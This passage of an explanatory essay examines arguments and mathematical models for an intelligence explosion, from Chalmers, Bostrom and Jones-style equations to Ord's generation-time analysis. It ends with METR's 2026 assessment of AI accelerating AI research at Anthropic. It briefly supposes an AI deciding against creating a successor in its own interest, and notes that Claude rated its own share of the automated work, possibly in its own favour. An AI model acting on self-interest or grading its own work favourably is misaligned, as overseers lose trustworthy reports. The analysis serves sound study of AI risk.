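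Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its interests. When he discussed a government ban at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States wouldn't impose one, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

### The premise that carries the weight

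Good's loop is in the step from AI+ to AI++. People build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. If the extra intelligence makes it a correspondingly better designer, it can design a machine that exceeds it by at least the same proportion, and so can its successor. Chalmers gave the name "proportionality thesis" to the assumption that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises in proportion. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on this thesis.

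Suppose that each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, starting with a human designer, and that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. The forty-ninth machine passes that mark. If the 10 percent gain instead halves with each new machine, no machine ever becomes more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the human. Machines design better machines in both cases, so their ability to do so isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

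The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take nearly half a century at one a year, and less than a year at one a week. To argue that the rise would be quick, Chalmers added that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He described an extreme case, in which each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. The first step takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. He didn't expect this to happen literally, because physics limits both speed and intelligence.

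His evidence for proportionality was thin. He pointed out that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough for him to invent a computer, while the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is not evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. Thorstad noted that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

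Thorstad's criticism succeeds against the example, but the thesis doesn't have to hold indefinitely. Chalmers allowed that it might hold only for one type of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also argued that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

### Bostrom's ratio

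Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, restated the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) in a form that allows for different speeds:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once the system does much of the work itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and how fast both rise depends on how recalcitrance changes.

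Suppose that a human-level system has an intelligence of 1, does all its own research, and starts out improving at a rate of one unit a year. Its effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. Four assumptions about difficulty give these results:

| When intelligence doubles, the difficulty... | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | A hundredfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 6 months | 3 months | just under 1 year |
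| stays the same | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 4.6 years |
| doubles | 1 year | 2 years | 99 years |
| quadruples | 1.5 years | 6 years | about 5,000 years |

All four systems improve themselves and start at the same pace. Growth is exponential if the difficulty stays the same. If the difficulty halves, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after exactly one year.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of Bostrom's chapter, lists his three categories of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff unlikely. Thorstad quotes an example in which people keep contributing at a steady rate while the system adds its own effort, which equals theirs at the start and grows with its intelligence. Under these assumptions, intelligence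 doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The example requires difficulty to fall as intelligence rises, as in the top row of the table. Bostrom argued from history that if computer systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months while the effort behind them stayed roughly constant, each doubling must have halved the difficulty of the next unit. But as Thorstad objects, the effort was not constant. By 2014, keeping chips improving at the same pace took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. The number of transistors on a chip is also a poor measure of intelligence. It grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

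Bostrom gave other reasons to expect that improvement would be easy. A system could read the whole Library of Congress or move to faster hardware, and the first emulated brain would leave plenty of room for quick improvements. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but sees no sign that such gains would continue for long. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* similarly called the spare hardware and unread text one-off gains, and thought that the case for a fast takeoff had to depend on a huge increase in effort. Bostrom also suggested that a single programming insight might be enough, which is possible, but he gave no evidence that such an insight exists.

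### Objections that would rule an explosion out

François Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

One of Chollet's arguments rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. In his view, octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are, so a machine can't become more and more intelligent without reference to a task.

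Yudkowsky replied with an example about tossing a coin that may be biased. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of heads at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, and costs very little if the coin is fair. The theorem treats every possible sequence of tosses as equally likely. Someone who really believed that would watch a coin land heads a thousand times in a row and still expect tails half the time. Our world has patterns, and a mind that can find more kinds of pattern does better at more tasks, which is why people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't. This seems a sufficient answer. The theorem is true, but it doesn't prevent machines from becoming more general than people.

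Chollet's argument from environment is harder to dismiss. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop human abilities, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He thought most of our intelligence is outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. Civilization as a whole may eventually build a superhuman AI, but that AI could no more build a better one by itself than any of us could.

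Yudkowsky answered that humans are too similar for their differences to reveal much. Even von Neumann had an ordinary-sized brain, and nobody could have inferred from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would never build rockets. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it was better than any human, despite the many centuries people had spent developing the game.

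AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can surpass what a civilization has learned. But the rules of Go fit on a page, so the program could play millions of games quickly and determine the winner of each. A machine trying to cure a disease has no such rules for the human body, so it has to wait for the results of trials. Programming is closer to Go, because a computer can run a new program and check the result. Chollet's argument therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in AI research, but it is a good reason to expect slower progress in subjects that depend on experiments.

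### Objections to its speed and size

Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion would be extraordinary and that its supporters haven't produced the strong evidence such a claim needs, though he doesn't say it is physically impossible. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty. Chalmers's "soon after" allows for growth at that rate, but Thorstad uses the same figure to show that exponential growth is often too slow to qualify.

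His best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He argues that replacing the researchers with machines won't make good ideas any more plentiful, although machines may be better at keeping track of what everyone already knows.

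Most people who model an intelligence explosion accept that new ideas get harder to find, and they include this in their equations. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how quickly AI adds research effort compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the returns to software research may be high enough for ever faster growth, but the evidence is inconclusive.

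Bottlenecks also limit the size of an explosion. If machines speed up the work that takes nine tenths of the time, and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Bottlenecks are Chollet's main objection in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, which is a milder position than the word "impossible" suggests.

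Yudkowsky agreed that the losses could be large. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster. He also expected intelligent systems to look for ways round a bottleneck and often find them, as people have done throughout economic history. Even if bottlenecks limited the speedup to tenfold, one year would bring ten years of progress. In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that the answer depends heavily on how far extra research labour can replace computing power.

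Nobody disputes Thorstad's point that physical limits will eventually stop the process, but they would prevent an explosion only if they lay close to human ability. Chalmers thought this unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the highest intelligence possible.

Chollet also pointed to the history of science, which he considered possibly the closest thing to a self-improving AI that we can observe. In his view, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and mathematics is not advancing significantly faster than it did in 1920. Yet far more people work in both fields than a century ago. Yudkowsky largely agreed that progress had not sped up in recent history, and blamed bureaucracy for this. He also argued that human researchers have to learn everything from the beginning, while a machine can copy what another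 machine knows.

Yudkowsky cited the exponential growth of the world economy against Chollet's more general claim that self-improving systems show linear progress at best. That growth disproves the general claim, but it is weak evidence about science, because an economy can also grow by adding workers and equipment. Chollet's comparison of half-centuries is also a matter of judgement, because nobody has a good unit for progress in physics. If he is roughly right, supporters of an intelligence explosion have to explain why adding millions of artificial researchers would work better than adding human ones did. The explanation may be that artificial researchers can be copied, but this is untested at that scale.

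### What is supposed to explode

Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The inference depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds rise exponentially. Chalmers had noticed that for almost any measure of intelligence that makes his argument work, another, such as its logarithm, makes it fail. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 rise tenfold each time, but their logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, so the percentage gains shrink. He therefore allowed only measures that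 agree with our intuitions about intelligence. But most of us have no intuition about whether one machine is two or ten times as intelligent as another, so this is little help in testing the proportionality thesis.

Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can be measured. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article defines them, but only by comparing one intelligence with another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, rejects ranking all minds from less to more intelligent. It argues that a very capable system may still fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show broad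 ability.

If intelligence isn't one quantity, the original premises don't have a clear meaning. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only some ability that machines can use to create machines with more of it, and programming is an obvious candidate. If programming ability explodes, other abilities will increase too, to the extent that they depend on it or that good programmers can build systems that have them. He thought this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

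The restatement saves the argument for an explosion but makes it less certain how much the explosion would matter, because programs might become superhuman at writing programs and remain mediocre at diplomacy or plumbing. It also lets researchers choose a quantity they can measure. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that recent models often track the efficiency of AI, the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, each as clever as before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody using such a model has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

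### The missing example

If self-improvement were as powerful as the argument claims, we might expect to have seen it by now. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025, stated that no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. Experiments designed to produce it had brought modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. People, not models, had come up with every major new design since 2023.

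El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, also argued that each gain was costing more. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU is a bad choice for this comparison because the best systems were already scoring about 90 out of 100 by 2024, so another gain of 16 points was impossible.

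His claim about autonomous self-improvement is stronger, but it doesn't contradict Good or Chalmers, whose loop begins with a machine better than people at designing machines. No such machine existed in November 2025. His claim also doesn't show that an explosion is impossible, since the first one would have no precedent. El Louadi replies that progress has followed smooth curves for years, with no sign of a threshold beyond which everything changes. But people did nearly all the research during those years, so the curves are weak evidence about what happens when machines do it.

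Ord uses a broader definition of recursive self-improvement, which includes cases where people still do almost all the work. By that definition, the process had started well before 2025. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better ways of training neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation in such networks. Ord thinks such help could lead to an explosion, speed up progress by some fixed multiple, or soon fizzle out.

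## The mathematics of self-improving AI

Most recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. Chalmers asked how much better each machine is than the last. The equation instead uses two numbers, which measure how much extra researchers help and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Jones's equation

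Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. Jones's equation is then

growth rate of *A* = *δ* · *L*^λ / *A*^β

where *δ* is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a given team can achieve halves every time technology doubles.

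With a fixed number of researchers, *A*^β keeps rising and growth fades away. Countries have avoided this by employing more researchers. Growth holds steady when *L*^λ rises exactly as fast as *A*^β, which means that

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *L*

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or *r*. For technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so *r* is 0.31. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology then improves by 1.25 percent a year.

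### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research. As in the labour explosion that Ord describes, let *A* measure the efficiency of its software, so that the number of artificial researchers, *L*, is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^λ / *A*^β = *c* · *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is another constant. Each doubling of *A* has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and progress accelerates along a hyperbola. If they are equal, *r* is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, *r* is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

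When *r* is above 1, the equation also gives a date. The time left until *A* becomes infinite is

1 / ((λ − β) × current growth rate)

so the growth rate is ten times its starting value when nine tenths of the time has passed. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove a more general version. If capability always rises at least as fast as some constant times a power of itself, and that power is above 1, it reaches infinity by a date they can bound.

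If *r* is below 1, better software can't keep progress accelerating by itself. Progress can still be rapid, because the workforce can also grow for other reasons, such as the construction of more data centres. Using an *r* of only 0.31, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the effective number of researchers grew fivefold a year for a decade, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level. That increase would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

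Ord's paper uses *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Its threshold is also 1, and for the AI research estimates discussed below, both quantities happen to be about 1.39. For technology in general, the *r* used here is 0.31 and Ord's is −0.65.

The equation fits best when *A* measures how efficiently AI systems run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also consider improvements that produce more capable systems instead of more copies. They get the same equation only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case capability gains would matter more than this assumption implies.

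*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models improvements in efficiency and capability separately. At first, only humans can do some research tasks, and extra copies of an AI don't help with those until a more capable AI can take them over. The feedback is therefore only as strong as the weaker of two effects: how fast better software enlarges the artificial workforce, and how fast the remaining human-only tasks stop limiting research. An explosion requires λ times the weaker effect to exceed β.

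### Estimates of *r*

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. It uses the number of published papers in each subfield as a stand-in for research effort, and compares this with estimates of how fast the software became more efficient. Its central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

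The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below the threshold, so the process could well fizzle out there.

Paper counts also miss much of the relevant research effort. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design that owes much to computer vision, so some of the effort behind them is counted under another subfield. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume that progress was steady. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates of *r* too high.

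Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that doesn't rely on paper counts, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, which puts growth in total research input at about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year. Output therefore grew slightly more slowly than input, which gives an *r* of about 0.96.

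This result is sensitive to the efficiency figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which also measures *r* by comparing growth rates, cites an estimate of only 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs. With that figure, *r* falls to 0.80. But OpenAI also used ideas from outside researchers, whose numbers probably grew more slowly than its own staff. Counting them would lower input growth and raise *r*.

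All these values also depend on the assumption that a shortage of computing power for experiments wouldn't hold the artificial researchers back. Under a standard assumption about how far labour can replace computing, Ho and Whitfill would divide their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. The evidence is therefore compatible with an explosion but doesn't show that full automation would cause one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had concluded only that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

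### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent improvements in training efficiency. The fifth then takes about a month and a half, and the ninth about 16 days. The total is

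4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Nine doublings at today's pace would take 40 months, so progress over the whole period averages only about 2.4 times today's pace. If the doublings continue to shorten by the same proportion, infinitely many of them fit into 19 months, so *A* becomes infinite less than two months after the ninth. The prediction of a tenfold pace therefore relies on the equation almost up to the date when it must fail. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

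Applying the equation to self-improving AI also takes it far outside the conditions it was designed for. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that it implies an infinite number of brilliant researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, when in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

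### The odd value of λ

In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because extra researchers get in each other's way. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, and having ten times as many multiplies it by 25.

The figure could mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, but it may well be an artifact of the data. If computing power caused some of the progress, the estimate would include its effects in the researchers' contribution. If the number of papers grew more slowly than the real effort, each paper would appear to contribute more than it did. The separate values of λ and β are also harder to estimate than their ratio. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, many pairs of values with the same ratio fit the data equally well.

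The tenfold calculation depends on the difference between λ and β, so the result depends on how one corrects the anomaly. If the ratio is right but λ is really 1, then β is 0.72, and the same method gives a tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17. If β is right and only λ is too high, lowering λ to 1 makes *r* 0.99, and progress doesn't accelerate.

### Solomonoff's four years

Computer scientists were working on similar models before economists took an interest. Ord describes one that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, published in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's extreme case:

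2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, computers are infinitely fast.

Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total design time to be finite. Suppose the first generation of machines needs two years to design the next. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. But if speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast, the total time has no limit. The first thousand generations take about 15 years and the first million about 29. In that case the machines improve forever, but their speed never becomes infinite.

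Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, but the eighteenfold growth in chip research shows otherwise. Ord also notes that a factory can't start making a new kind of chip as soon as somebody has designed it.

### Why generation time matters

In Jones's equation, improvement is continuous, so every small gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real feedback comes in steps, because an AI system has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and he proves that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

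Under his theorem, *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the total gain in *A* must have no upper limit.

To see why, suppose that each generation takes three months and that *A* grows to *A* + *A*² each time. Starting from 1, the values are:

| Months | *A* | Average doubling time in the last generation |
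|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 3 | 2 | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 42 | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,806 | 17 days |

In the continuous version of the same rule, *A* reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has reached only 2. In the stepwise version, *A* is finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each adds a finite amount. Its doubling time still shrinks towards zero, so someone who tracked only the doubling time might expect a singularity.

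After two years, *A* in this example is still finite, but it is about 10⁵², more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

Even small gains are enough for a singularity if the generations shorten fast enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, adding just 1 to *A* each time makes it infinite after two years. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the model's training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. If only the software tools changed, the AI would probably soon run out of ways to improve them.

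He therefore considers a different path plausible. Progress would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't fall further, and level off as *A* approaches some limit. He suggests that governments might find out how far along this path the industry is by requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### Kurzweil's middle case

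Some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity, even in a continuous model. Ord found that Kurzweil had proposed one in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* · log *A*

This equation holds, for example, if *A* is the number of artificial researchers and the productivity of each rises slowly with the population, in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. That logarithm then grows exponentially. If it doubles every year and *A* starts at 2, *A* reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over the next four years. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, preferred this form. He thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

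Squaring the logarithm in the equation is enough to produce a finite-time singularity, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two forms apart. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation. An *r* above 1 in today's data is some evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't determine what happens when *A* is a thousand times larger.

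Even an infinite *A* may be harmless if *A* measures something narrow. Suppose *A* is the average number of tasks an AI completes per mistake. *A* is about 100 at 99 percent accuracy, about 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at 100 percent. An AI could reach 100 percent on routine office tasks and still be unable to do original research.

### Why the date stays uncertain

In all these models the date follows exactly from the starting values. Li and colleagues instead let ideas arrive at random. Each idea multiplies *A* by a fixed factor, and ideas come faster on average as *A* grows. Randomness leaves the threshold unchanged, so an explosion is certain when *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but the date becomes a range. With the λ and β that Chan and colleagues used, and the same initial pace, the range depends on how large the ideas are:

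| Effect of each idea on *A* | Average time to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| Adds 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

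The date depends more on luck when progress comes from a few large ideas than when it comes from many small ones, whose effects average out. Li and colleagues stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and don't forecast real events. Nobody knows the typical size of an idea or how to count ideas.

The forecast's uncertainty doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining, even for someone who knows λ, β and the size of the ideas, because the process after each idea is a faster copy of the whole. If every idea doubles *A* and the expected wait for the next one is a month, the explosion is 4.2 months away on average, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. If the expected wait is a week, the same numbers apply in weeks. To be 95 percent sure of finishing a twelve-month response in time, a government would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least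 5.6 months. In this calculation, the expected doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when full automation arrives, so a government that started then would be too late to be that sure.

Detecting the acceleration may also take too long. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea arrive and has to distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth with at most a 5 percent chance of error. If each idea adds 1 percent, the observer needs about 6.6 months and has about ten months left. If each idea doubles *A*, the observer needs about 17 months and has, on average, fewer than two months left. A real observer would need longer because they would see less.

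Uncertainty about *r* widens the range much further, because an *r* only slightly above 1 leads to an explosion after a very long wait. As an illustration, Li and colleagues used a distribution that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74 percent chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait has a 15 percent chance of exceeding five years and a 7 percent chance of exceeding ten. The average wait in these cases is infinite, even though an explosion is certain in all of them.

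A fixed delay removes the explosion date. Li and colleagues consider a model in which an improvement enlarges the artificial workforce only after a set time, for example because a company has to train and release a new system. *A* then remains finite on every date, however short the delay and however large *r* is. The proof assumes that the delay applies to all AI labour, so it doesn't cover a company that can use some improvements immediately. When *r* is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and an *r* of 1.39, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, as in Kurzweil's equation. At that rate, software a thousand times as efficient as today's would be a million times as efficient as today's after 6.4 months, and a trillion times as efficient after another 6.4 months.

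## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the models in the previous section begin when AI takes over all AI research. No company has reached that point, but the leading ones now use AI at nearly every stage of their work. In 2026, one of them let outside researchers measure the effect, and they estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. Much of the evidence for that estimate is secret. A doubling is also far less than an intelligence explosion, which would compress years of progress into months or less.

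### METR's study of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and examined internal data, including records of training and computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A German translation of the summary appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

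The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the estimated rate, scores rise almost as much in one year as they used to in two.

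Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval accounts only for scatter in the scores and not for doubts about what the scores mean.

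METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, but considers this number very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a great deal when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the earlier one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.

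This distinction matters because Anthropic's August risk report seemed to contradict METR. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Progress can be twice as fast as it was a year ago even if AI has not doubled its speed. But METR also read a private version of the report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

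Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it described the kinds of evidence that were missing. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, so readers must rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible reason, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors like companies that improve quickly.

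Scores on the index may also rise faster than the models' usefulness, because it concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and companies can train models directly on such tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and more tasks with many steps than Epoch AI's original, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He considers programming more important for a feedback loop, so the difference may be an advantage. But METR saw signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

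The earlier pace may also be a poor baseline, because METR suspects that Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. Suppose its index rose by 10 points a year in that period when 13 would have been normal. A rise of 19 points would then be 1.9 times the company's old pace but only about 1.5 times the normal one, so part of the acceleration would be catching up. New methods can also speed up progress without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

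METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with the Mythos model and that the trend is otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

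### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies publish their own figures on how much of the research they have automated. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected these:

| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New code in its codebase that Claude wrote | over 90 percent (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research and engineering work at the level "AI collaborates" or above | over 90 percent |
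| Anthropic | Research and engineering work that Claude "leads" | 26 percent (August 2026), up from under 1 percent in February |
| Anthropic | AI agents working at any one time | about 30,000 (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | AI workdays for each human workday in research | 5.7 (November 2026) |

Anthropic's index of automated research has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. When Claude "leads", people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic found no measured part of its research in which Claude works fully autonomously. It used its own models to assign the ratings, which may have biased the results in Claude's favour.

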